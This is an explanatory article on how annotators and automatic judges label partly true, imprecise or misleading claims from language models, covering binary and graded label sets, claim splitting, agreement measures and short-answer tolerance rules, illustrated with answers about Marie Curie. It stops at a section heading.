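# Graded and binary labels for partly true and misleading claims made by language models

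## What an annotator is asked to decide

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often mix correct statements and errors in the same answer. To find out how often a model is wrong, researchers and companies hire annotators to compare its answers with evidence and label them. They then use the labels to score the model. Other language models now do some of this labelling.

An annotator labels claims, which are statements in a model's answer that someone can check. For example, "Marie Curie died in 1934" is a claim, but "Marie Curie was an inspiration" is not. An atomic claim states only one fact. The annotator picks a verdict from a fixed label set. A binary label is one of two verdicts, such as supported or unsupported. A graded label is one of three or more ordered verdicts, and a middle label is any verdict between the two ends of that scale.

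Researchers disagree about how many labels annotators should have to choose from. In the influential paper *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) objected to a single yes-or-no verdict on a long answer because such answers mix true and false information. They also objected to a label for partial support because they thought its definition "may be subjective" and would probably lower agreement. Instead, they split each answer into atomic claims and gave each claim a binary label.

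### Four answers about Marie Curie

Suppose a language model gives four answers about the physicist and chemist Marie Curie:

1. Asked about her Nobel Prizes, it answers that she won in physics in 1903 and in medicine in 1911.
2. Asked when she won her first prize, it answers "in the early twentieth century".
3. Asked whether the French academies accepted her, it answers that the Academy of Medicine elected her in 1922.
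4. Asked for an account of the 1903 physics prize, it names only her.

The first answer contains an error, because Curie's 1911 prize was in chemistry, according to *Professor Dr Marie Curie-Skłodowska*, a biography by the German science academy Leopoldina. The second answer is correct but vague, since the model could have given the year. The third is correct but incomplete. Curie was the first woman elected to the Academy of Medicine, which received her on 14 February 1922, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les médecins célèbrent leur première académicienne*. But the Academy of Sciences had rejected her on 23 January 1911, choosing the physicist Édouard Branly by two votes, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Scandal and Recovery (1910 -1913)*. As for the fourth answer, Curie received only a quarter of the 1903 prize. Pierre Curie received another quarter and Henri Becquerel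 half, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Nobel Prize in Physics 1903*.

### Support and truth

Researchers usually ask annotators to decide whether a particular source supports a claim, which is a narrower task than deciding whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues argued for the narrower task because they thought truthfulness should depend on a source that the reader trusts. They checked biographies against Wikipedia, since biographies consist mostly of specific facts and Wikipedia covers people reasonably well.

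An annotator may find no support for a true claim because the source omits it or because they looked in the wrong part of the source. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, they attributed 23% to errors that can be found only by reading a whole page, often because the page lacks a fact it should contain. One of these claims placed the actress Julia Faye in the film *Cleopatra* (1934). Faye's Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her, which is good evidence against the claim but not proof. In 10% of the 30 cases, the annotators had made a mistake. For example, they had rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*, which is missing from Arbore's page but appears on the page for *Românul*.

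A source can also support a false claim. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia supported this, but a Wikipedia table listed only one such award.

### Kinds of label set

The simplest instruction is binary. Min and colleagues' annotators first marked any atomic claim that was clearly unrelated to the question as Irrelevant. They then checked the rest against English Wikipedia and marked each one Supported or Not-supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, still uses these last two labels.

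One binary instruction can be much stricter than another. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), annotators judged a whole passage and could answer yes only if the source clearly backed every part. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail made a passage "not fully attributable".

An annotator with only two verdicts has to make a choice about each of the Curie answers. If the annotator labels the first answer as a whole, they must either fail a sentence that is right except for the field or pass it with the error. They must give the second answer the same mark as an exact date or the same mark as a wrong one. The third passes if the only test is whether a source confirms the 1922 election, but fails under the attribution rule if the annotator thinks the 1911 rejection is important context. Every sentence of the fourth may pass on its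 own, so the annotator has to decide whether to fail the answer for the names it leaves out.

Adding a third verdict to true and false does not necessarily create a scale. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people write 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators marked each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Annotators could choose Supported only if the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true". NotEnoughInfo was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle either way. These verdicts have no natural order, because an unsettled claim is not halfway between true and false.

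Thorne and colleagues had to decide how much evidence is needed to refute a claim. Their test case was the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer. They told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were to set aside their own knowledge of the world. Most people would instead call the claim refuted. For claims like this, *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor dataset, had annotators ask themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" Yes meant Refuted and no meant not enough information. Many annotators would presumably feel misled about Shakira, so the same claim and sentence could be labelled Refuted.

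An ordered three-level set puts partial support in the middle. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied systems that look up documents and cite them sentence by sentence. Their judges chose Full Support if the cited passage backed all of the sentence, Partial Support if it backed some of it, and No Support if it backed none. The instructions for the automatic judge, GPT-4o, included a test of whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence. One sentence in the study linked the strain in Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer to the 11-year age gap and Mayer's reputation as a playboy, and added that Swift felt taken advantage of. The cited passage mentioned the age gap and the reputation but not Swift's feelings, and both the human judge and GPT-4o chose Partial Support. Human judges working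 from scratch chose Partial Support for about a quarter of 6,742 sentences, and GPT-4o chose it for more than a third of them.

Journalists who check politicians have gone further. At the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, writers and editors choose among six ratings, which PolitiFact's *About the Texas Truth-O-Meter* defines roughly as follows:

| Rating | When it applies |
|---|---|
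| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but with important details left out or things taken out of context |
| Mostly False | Some truth, but critical facts ignored that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

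This scale measures several things at once. Accuracy matters at every level, missing information separates the upper four, and absurdity separates the lowest two. An annotator could label the answer about Curie's election to the Academy of Medicine Mostly True, because it is accurate but needs more information, or Mostly False, because it omits her rejection in 1911, which would give a different impression. Two annotators who agree on all the facts could therefore choose labels two levels apart.

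The order of the labels carries information that a plain list of categories lacks. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* that rating a true statement mostly true is a smaller mistake than rating it half true. They also warned that the distances between neighbouring levels need not be equal. Nobody has shown that the step from True to Mostly True is as large as the step from Mostly False to False.

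### Three meanings of a middle label

People use middle labels when a claim is partly true, when the annotator is unsure, or when the evidence is insufficient.

The first Curie answer is partly true, and an annotator with the Leopoldina biography can tell with certainty which part is right and which is wrong. If the annotator has only the Nobel Prize website's page on 1903, the evidence for the rest of the answer is insufficient, because the page confirms the physics prize but has nothing on 1911. Uncertainty differs from both partial truth and insufficient evidence. If the only source for Curie's election to the Academy of Medicine is the French newspaper article, an annotator who reads little French has all the evidence but cannot be confident of the verdict.

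Label sets differ in which of these situations they can express. Under the instructions of Thakur and colleagues, the first Curie answer gets Partial Support with either source, because each source supports only part of the sentence. The label is the same whether the source contradicts the second part or omits it. A *FEVEROUS* annotator needed evidence for every piece of a claim to call it Supported, but evidence against only one piece to call it Refuted. The whole answer is therefore Refuted with the biography, even though half of it is right. With only the 1903 page, the verdict is probably not enough information.

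Neither set has a label for an unsure annotator. Thakur and colleagues instructed the judge, if unsure, to "use your best judgment" and still pick one of the three levels. An unsure judge may well pick the middle level as the safest, and readers of the data then cannot tell doubt from partial support. The difference matters because a partly true claim needs correction, a claim without enough evidence needs another source, and an annotator's doubt calls for a second opinion or a clearer instruction.

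### From labels to a score

With binary labels on atomic claims, the usual score is the share of claims that the source supports. If an answer contains 30 atomic claims and Wikipedia supports 24 of them, the answer scores 80%. Min and colleagues averaged this score over each system's answers, leaving out cases in which it declined to answer. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI scored 71.5%.

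According to Min and colleagues, the calculation assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims are equally important. The score measures precision, the share of a model's claims that the source supports. It does not measure what the model left out, so an account of the 1903 prize that names only Marie Curie could score 100%.

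PerplexityAI scored 71.5%. Going by the published shares of each label, annotators marked about 12% of its claims Not-supported and another 16% Irrelevant. An Irrelevant claim lowered the score as much as a Not-supported one, so the score alone doesn't show how many claims were unsupported.

Graded labels also require a decision about how much a middle label counts. Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. In their example, an answer has three sentences. One citation partly supports the first, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. The weights add up to 1.5, so the weighted precision is 0.75 (1.5 divided by two citations) and the weighted recall is 0.5 (1.5 divided by three sentences).

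The same labels can also be made binary. A strict collapse counts the middle label as a failure, which lowers the precision in this example from 0.75 to 0.5. A lenient collapse counts it as a pass, which raises the precision to 1. Giving the middle label half weight is also a convention, since Roitero and colleagues warn about unequal distances between labels. The half weight makes sense only if the middle label means partly true. If it means that the annotator could not settle the claim, half a point would reward the model for the annotator's difficulty.

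### Measuring agreement

If two annotators who follow the same instruction often choose different labels, the instruction or the label set may be at fault. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of claims on which they chose the same label. But people who guess will also agree some of the time, and very often if one label is much more common than the others.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* sets out, it is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance:

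κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. Suppose that annotators A and B label 100 claims, with these invented counts:

| | B: supported | B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 84 | 6 |
| A: unsupported | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 claims, so P_o is 0.88. P_e is found by multiplying the two annotators' shares for each label and adding the results; *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the general form. Each annotator marked 90% of the claims supported and 10% unsupported, so P_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.18, about 0.33. It is much lower than the raw agreement because the annotators would be expected to agree on 82% of the claims if both had guessed in those proportions.

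The value of kappa depends on how one defines chance. One definition in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* has each observer toss a fair coin. P_e is then 0.5, and the same table yields a kappa of 0.76.

Min and colleagues reported only percent agreement: 96% for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. If both annotators used the three labels in the same proportions as the whole PerplexityAI set, they would agree about 55% of the time by chance, and 88% agreement would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.73. That is more than twice the kappa in the invented table, which also has 88% agreement.

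Percent agreement and kappa also differ in measured data. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers judge, yes or no, whether short texts were consistent with a source. The workers agreed 60.5% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.07. Two experts labelling a set of disputed cases began at 75.7% and 0.49 and reached 93.2% and 0.85 after discussing their differences. The study also tested how consistently language models labelled texts under four differently worded prompts. Llama 3 and Mistral had similar percent agreement, 71.7% and 73.2%, but kappas of 0.22 and 0.46. These figures are Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Thorne and colleagues also used it and found 0.68 for their three verdicts, with five annotators on each of 7,506 claims.

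Annotators can agree on a wrong label, so high agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the labels from annotators or automatic judges with a reference label, which they treat as correct.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so it ignores any order in the labels. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between distant levels more heavily than one between neighbours. It equals one minus the ratio of weighted observed disagreement to weighted expected disagreement. For example, suppose two annotators each label 100 claims, marking 40 as fully supported, 20 as partly supported and 40 as unsupported, and they disagree on 20 claims. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 regardless of which levels they disagree between. If a disagreement between neighbours counts half as much as one between full and no support, weighted kappa is 0.79 when all 20 disagreements are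 between neighbours and 0.58 when all 20 are between full and no support. Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, and it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered or unordered label sets.

Weighted kappa makes sense only if the labels have a real order. If a researcher places "not enough evidence" between "supported" and "refuted", two annotators get partial credit for agreement when one found a contradiction and the other found nothing.

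## Claims that are mostly right

Evidence partly supports a claim when it backs at least one part of the claim but not every part. The first Curie answer is partly supported because she won the physics prize in 1903, but her 1911 prize was in chemistry, not medicine. A claim with ten details is partly supported whether one or nine of them are wrong. The evidence may contradict the unsupported parts or not mention them.

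Researchers either give annotators a middle label for such claims or split each claim until every part can take a binary label.

### Rules for partly supported claims

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to check summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays against the patients' records. The clinicians could label a claim Supported only if the records fully backed it. They used Not Supported both for claims the records partly supported and for claims the records contradicted. A third label, Not Addressed, was for claims the records did not mention, since these may be new information that a clinician wants to add.

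One sentence in a model-written summary gave a patient's age and sex, diagnosis, three symptoms and four earlier conditions. It breaks into nine atomic claims, and the study's automatic judge marked seven of them Supported. The judge found no mention of vomiting and no record of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The whole sentence is Not Supported under the clinicians' guidelines, the same label that an entirely wrong sentence would get.

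*CLATTER* (2025) is a method for detecting unsupported statements in model output. A judge model splits the claim into components and rejects the whole claim if the source contradicts even one component or doesn't settle whether it is true. *MiniCheck* (2024), which checks claims against a document, also accepts a claim that has been split into parts only if every part passes.

Other schemes give partial support its own level. *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of numerical claims for fact-checking, labels partly incorrect claims "Conflicting". WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, has a "partially supported" label, as Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*.

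*CREDENCE* (2026), another fact-checking method, describes two rules for combining the verdicts on a claim's parts. Under the first, the majority verdict wins. Under the second, the claim is refuted if any part is refuted, and otherwise undecided if any part is undecided. A claim with two supported parts and one refuted part is therefore supported under the first rule and refuted under the second. Error rates from two studies are hard to compare unless both have published the rule they used.

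### Splitting an answer with FActScore

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) replaces the middle label with the fraction of a text's atomic claims that are supported. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, sentences contained 4.4 atomic claims on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A strict binary label on such a text hides large differences. For example, two biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan both contain errors, so both would score 0 under a binary label, but FActScore gives one 66.7% and the other 10%.

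The first Curie answer, written as one sentence, would go through these steps:

1. A language model, InstructGPT, breaks the sentence into short statements: Curie won the physics prize in 1903, and Curie won the medicine prize in 1911.
2. Human annotators revise the list. In the original study they split InstructGPT's statements further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
3. Other annotators check each statement against Wikipedia. They mark the first Supported and the second Not-supported.
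4. The score is the supported share of the list.

The Curie answer scores 0 when graded as a whole and 1/2 after the split. The score of 1/2 reflects the correct half, and the labels show where the error is.

### How the cut changes the score

The score of 1/2 depends on where InstructGPT and the annotators cut the sentence. Other cuts are just as easy to defend:

| Cut | Atomic claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
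| None | The whole sentence | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| By prize | Won physics in 1903; won medicine in 1911 | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Adding one detail at a time | Won a Nobel Prize; won in physics; won physics in 1903; won in medicine; won medicine in 1911 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| By field and year | Won in physics; won in 1903; won in medicine; won in 1911 | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The answer has one wrong word in every row. Under the majority rule in *CREDENCE*, splitting the answer by prize gives a tie, and splitting it by field and year makes it pass.

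The same thing happens in real data. In an example from Min and colleagues, a sentence said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television shows, but Wikipedia supported only one of the appearances. Annotators marked four of the sentence's eight atomic claims Supported. Of those four, one identified *ASAP* as a TV show and another spelled out its initials. The sentence scores 50%, although only a third of the appearances had support.

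Wanner and colleagues measured the effect on biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, splitting the same text into atomic claims with several methods. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a grammar-based method that often produced nonsense, such as the claim "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The methods that only prompted a language model all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, so the number of claims varied far more than the average score did.

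Small differences can still matter when researchers rank models. Vicuna 7B scored higher than Vicuna 13B with one version of FActScore's own splitting prompt (35.2% to 34.1%), but lower with another (34.9% to 35.7%).

*VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, found even smaller effects. A manual check of 120 splits found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or a part that needed further splitting. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120. The small change is reassuring for an average over many answers, but much less so for a single sentence like the Curie answer.

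Splitting claims as finely as possible is not always best, at least for automatic judges. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, merged and split claims to vary the number of facts in each. The best number depended on the judge model. One version of Llama 7B was most confident with claims that contained two facts, and confidence closely tracked accuracy in their tests.

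### Smaller units and agreement

Min and colleagues rejected a partial-support label partly because they expected annotators to disagree about it. The best-known evidence that smaller units improve agreement comes from *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which compared two ways of rating how faithful a long summary is to its source.

Krishna and colleagues used 120 summaries from two datasets. SQuALITY contains summaries of English science fiction stories, and PubMed contains summaries of biomedical articles. Under the first method, three annotators each rated a whole summary, from 1 to 100 for SQuALITY and on a five-point scale for PubMed. Under the second, the researchers split the summaries at conjunctions and punctuation into units that were often single clauses. Three annotators judged whether each unit was faithful, and the summary's score was the average of an annotator's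 judgments.

The standard deviation, which measures how far apart the annotators' scores were, fell in every setting. All figures are on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

This test compared units of different sizes. It can't isolate the effect of the number of label levels, because whole summaries got a graded rating and clauses got a binary one. A comparison of label sets would need annotators to judge the same clauses once with two levels and once with three or more. The SQuALITY ratings also came from an earlier study with different annotators.

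Some of the fall in standard deviation comes from averaging over clauses. If two annotators disagree on 2 of a summary's 20 clauses, their scores differ by at most 10 points, and are the same if the two disagreements cancel out. A single rating of the whole summary isn't averaged in this way. Summary scores can therefore have a low standard deviation even when annotators disagree on individual clauses.

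Chung and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because their clinicians used the same three labels for both sentences and atomic claims. In model-written summaries, the clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims and 84.7% of sentences. In summaries written by doctors, they agreed on 73.3% of atomic claims and 66.6% of sentences. Splitting sentences into claims may have helped more with the doctors' summaries because it also left fewer statements that nobody could verify, such as fragments and instructions. These made up 19.8% of the doctors' sentences but only 0.4% of the atomic claims.

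Splitting sentences into atomic claims improved agreement mostly on easy claims and did little for disputed ones. When at least one clinician had chosen Not Supported, agreement was only about a third for both sentences and atomic claims. Agreement in this subset is bound to be low because it excludes every claim that all three clinicians marked Supported.

### What splitting can lose

If the evidence supports a whole claim, it must support every part. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) uses this rule to check whether a model's verdicts are consistent. The reverse holds only if the parts together contain everything that the original claim asserted. A careless split can turn a false or unsupported claim into a list of true ones:

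| Claim | Parts that are true | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Curie won in chemistry in 1903 and in physics in 1911 | She won in chemistry, in physics, in 1903 and in 1911 | Which field goes with which year |
| Curie's share of the 1903 prize was larger than Becquerel's | Curie had a share; Becquerel had a share | The comparison |
| Most of the 1903 prize went to Curie | Some of the 1903 prize went to Curie | "Most" |
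| Only Curie won the 1903 prize | Curie won the 1903 prize | "Only" |
| The Academy of Medicine elected Curie because the Academy of Sciences had rejected her | One academy rejected her; the other elected her | The cause |

An annotator who splits a conditional claim into parts and checks each one may mark the model wrong for things it never claimed. For example, the sentence "the patient can go home if the fever stays down" asserts neither that the patient can go home nor that the fever will stay down.

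Even the examples that researchers use to teach splitting sentences into atomic claims can leave out a word. *Factuality* (O'Connor, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a prompt from the MiniCheck study in which a sentence says that a parkway opened after "almost two decades of community requests". The corresponding atomic claim drops "almost".

Splitting a text into atomic claims can also create claims that make no sense. A summary in the study by Chung and colleagues listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart, and the conditions that the tests had ruled out. One of the resulting claims was that the heart ultrasound showed no sign of an infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot detect.

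A stricter definition of an atomic claim prevents some of these losses. *AtomEval* (2026), a method for checking whether a rewritten claim keeps its meaning, includes in each atomic fact any words that affect its truth, including negations, quantities, comparisons and words such as "only". *DecMetrics* (2025) tests the finished list by putting the parts back together and estimating whether they still imply the original claim. The list in the first row of the table should fail that test, because nothing in it links chemistry to 1903.

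A text can mislead even when every atomic claim in it is true, because some meaning depends on several sentences together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in summaries of novels and television episodes. In their example, Mike is violent before he and Amy break up and she goes out with John. Moving the outing to the start makes it look like the cause of the violence, although each event still happened.

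They then tested whether automatic judges scored the faithful summaries above the rearranged ones, using a measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore with GPT-4o mini scored 50.45, while the same model scored 64.23 when it judged each summary whole. Splitting the summaries removed nearly all the information needed to distinguish the two kinds, but judging them whole was not reliable either.

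Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, found similar losses with single claims. They had small open models check the who, what, when, where, why and how of each claim separately. On a sample of FEVER claims, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. It rose to 78.7% when the model also compared the evidence it had found with the full claim. Separate checking lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the extra comparison recovered about half of the loss. Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid set of questions rather than splitting itself.

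Other results are mixed:

- *MiniCheck* found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting, which multiplied the cost by two to four.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a gain on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but almost none when the judge saw the same evidence for every part.
- *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse, because some questions drew the model away from the main point.
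- *QuanTemp* reported a large improvement from splitting numerical claims, although some errors came from cutting too finely.

Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a judge model often accepted an unsplit claim when the evidence supported only part of it. All these results concern automatic judges, and human annotators may find it easier to keep the full claim in mind while they check its parts.

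### Whether splitting makes middle labels unnecessary

*OpenFActScore* repeats the original argument that splitting text into atomic claims avoids subjective partial-support labels. The argument works for claims that list separate facts, such as a patient's symptoms and earlier conditions. Each item is either in the patient's records or not, and the fraction of supported items is more informative than a partial-support label because it comes with a list of the errors.

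Splitting a claim into atomic facts works less well when one fact is itself partly right. Min and colleagues examined the atomic claims on which two annotators had disagreed and attributed about 70% of the disagreements to real doubt over whether the source supported the claim. One claim was that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He was not known as one, but he had produced a music video. Another claim described a building as the first in Edmonton with a certificate from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Wikipedia described it only as the city's first project to reach LEED Gold, one level of certificate. Splitting either claim further would not settle whether it was supported. Such cases were uncommon in the biographies, but Min and colleagues warned that their method does not suit more nuanced or debatable subjects. WiCE kept a middle label even after splitting, so annotators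 could mark a part of a claim as partially supported.

Causal claims are especially hard to settle by splitting, because the causal link itself is often the doubtful part. One atomic claim in the study by Chung and colleagues was that taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone had led to a patient's altered mental state. The records confirmed the switch and the mental state. Doctors blamed an infection, but according to one note, the patient's pain medication might have complicated matters. The automatic judge received the same seven facts from the records in different orders. It labeled the claim Not Supported when the most relevant facts came first and Supported when the facts were in chronological order. Under the clinicians' guidelines, the claim would be Not Supported if the records back only part of it, while a scheme with a middle label could record that the medication may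 have contributed.

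## Claims that are correct but imprecise

Splitting does not help with the second Curie answer, which dates her first Nobel Prize to "the early twentieth century", because that is a single true fact. FActScore would label it Supported, as it would the exact year, 1903.

A claim is imprecise if it is true but less specific than the question requires. "In the early twentieth century" is precise enough for someone who asked for the century, but not for someone who asked for the year. Imprecision differs from partial support because the evidence supports the whole of an imprecise claim.

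### Imprecise, inaccurate, hedged and vague

Four answers to the question about Curie's first prize show the differences:

| Answer | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "In 1900" | Inaccurate | It rules out the true year |
| "In the twentieth century" | Imprecise | It is true, but fits a hundred different years |
| "Probably in 1903" | Hedged | It names the exact year with less than full confidence |
| "Early in the century" | Vague | Nobody can say in which year "early" stops |

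An answer can be both imprecise and vague, such as "in the early twentieth century" when the correct answer is 1903. The vagueness is harmless here because 1903 is early on any reading. "About 1900" is harder to label because it is true if "about" allows three years either way and false if it allows only one. Annotators need a rule for how many years "about" allows.

A model can show doubt by hedging or by being less precise, but the two give the reader different information. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) uses Einstein's date of birth as an example. From "Probably March 10, 1879", the reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. The answer "1879" gives only the part the model is confident about.

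### Loose talk and closeness to the truth

People routinely accept claims that are slightly false. In *Pragmatic Halos* (1999), the linguist Peter Lasersohn calls this tolerance pragmatic slack. On his account, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false if she arrived fifteen seconds after three, but it is close enough for most purposes. Lauer, in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, gives the example of a speaker who says five hundred people were at a rally, knowing there were 489. Words such as "exactly" reduce the slack. An annotator who checks only literal truth will fail these loose claims, which are usually acceptable, and pass imprecise claims, which are true but may not be acceptable.

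How much imprecision is acceptable depends on what the listener needs to know. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. "The townspeople are asleep" is good enough if a few people are awake at home, but not if the same number are standing guard.

Philosophers use the term truthlikeness for a related idea, an ordering of statements by how close they come to the truth. A false statement can rank above a true one that contains very little information. Suppose a reader wants to know the year of Curie's first prize. If the model says 1904 instead of 1903, the reader is one year out. If it says "the early twentieth century", and "early" means 1901 to 1930, a reader who picks a year at random from that range will be almost 13 years out on average. With "the twentieth century", the average error is nearly 48 years.

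The ranking can change with the reader's purpose. A reader who wants only the century is better off with the vague answer than with "1900", which is off by only three years but strictly belongs to the nineteenth century. Lasersohn saw little hope of a general measure of closeness to the truth, and proposed separate measures for time, shape and so on. The distance between years is easy to measure, but it is much less clear whether medicine or physics is closer to chemistry, so truthlikeness is little help in judging the wrong field in the first Curie answer.

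### Tolerance rules in short-answer tests

Test designers need written rules for how much imprecision to accept. SimpleQA, a widely used test from OpenAI, has 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare each answer with a reference answer and grade it correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, and not attempted if it neither fully contains nor contradicts it.

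By that definition, the answer "in the early twentieth century" gets the grade Not attempted, the same as "I don't know". Wei and colleagues tried to keep such cases rare by having question writers ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

For numbers, the answer had to match the reference to its last significant figure. The instructions applied this rule inconsistently, accepting 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a stated range for each question. Small counts and inherently exact quantities still needed an exact match. Most numbers up to 10,000 got a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%.

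The new ranges changed some verdicts. One question asked how many UN Volunteers had served in 2019. The reference answer was 8,282, and a model's answer of 8,333 went from Incorrect to Correct. Another asked for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the new rule accepted any answer within about 5% of 2,111,578, even though "exact" normally rules out approximation. The ranges alone raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

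Both sets of instructions use the example of a paper with 120,000 citations, to which Haas and colleagues gave a range of 118,000 to 122,000. The written rules lead to these grades:

| Answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 124k | Correct | Incorrect |
| 100k | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Around 100k | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| More than 50k | Not attempted | Not attempted |

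"More than 50k" is true but imprecise. "Around 100k" is at best a loose approximation and would be graded Incorrect without the word "around". Graders can also overuse the third grade, Not attempted. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of the same kind, found that SimpleQA's instructions led the grader to mark some irrelevant or garbled answers Not attempted instead of Incorrect. A count of Not attempted answers can therefore include refusals, true but imprecise answers, and nonsense.

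### The extra grades in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests whether models fail to answer questions because they never stored a fact or because they can't recall it. It adapts SimpleQA's instructions and uses four grades: CORRECT, INCORRECT, PARTIALLY and OTHER.

They summarise PARTIALLY as correct at a different level of detail. "Photographer" gets this grade when the reference answer is "documentary photographer". But the full instructions also include closely related outcomes, such as "end-stage kidney disease" for "chronic kidney disease", which is no less specific than the reference. OTHER covers refusals, irrelevant answers, and answers that neither give nor contradict the reference. "Around 100k" and "more than 50k" are both OTHER when the reference is 120k. An imprecise description is therefore graded PARTIALLY and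 an imprecise number OTHER. The Curie answer could reasonably get either grade, since it is a less specific version of "1903" but also an imprecise number.

To check the grading, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 responses. The two models agreed on 98.2% of them. Most of the roughly 75 disagreements were on responses that Gemini had graded PARTIALLY or OTHER. Less than 5% of responses in the study received these grades. If the same was true in this sample, the two models disagreed on at least 18% of the responses Gemini graded PARTIALLY or OTHER, and on less than 1% of the rest. The overall agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the models can identify imprecise answers.

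Some disagreements were about how much imprecision to allow. A model was asked how many iPhone 11s Apple had sold and answered "approximately 160 million", while the reference answer was 159.2 million. Gemini marked this CORRECT and GPT-5 marked it INCORRECT. Calderon and colleagues agreed with Gemini's label because they considered the rounding acceptable, although their instructions also required a match to the last significant figure.

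The main analysis excluded both grades because Calderon and colleagues thought any weight for them would be subjective. A model's score on a question was the number of CORRECT responses divided by the total number of CORRECT and INCORRECT ones. The researchers still kept PARTIALLY as an option because it had made the grader more stable in early trials. An uncounted grade can be useful because it keeps doubtful answers out of the other categories.

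They also tried giving PARTIALLY a weight of 0.51. A fact counted as known if its score was above 0.5, so this was in effect a lenient collapse. The change made little difference for the strongest models and mattered most for models that give many imprecise answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of facts known rose from 87.7% to 88.7%. For Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model, the share of facts it could reproduce when shown the original context rose from 14.3% to 21.6%.

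### Scoring several levels of detail

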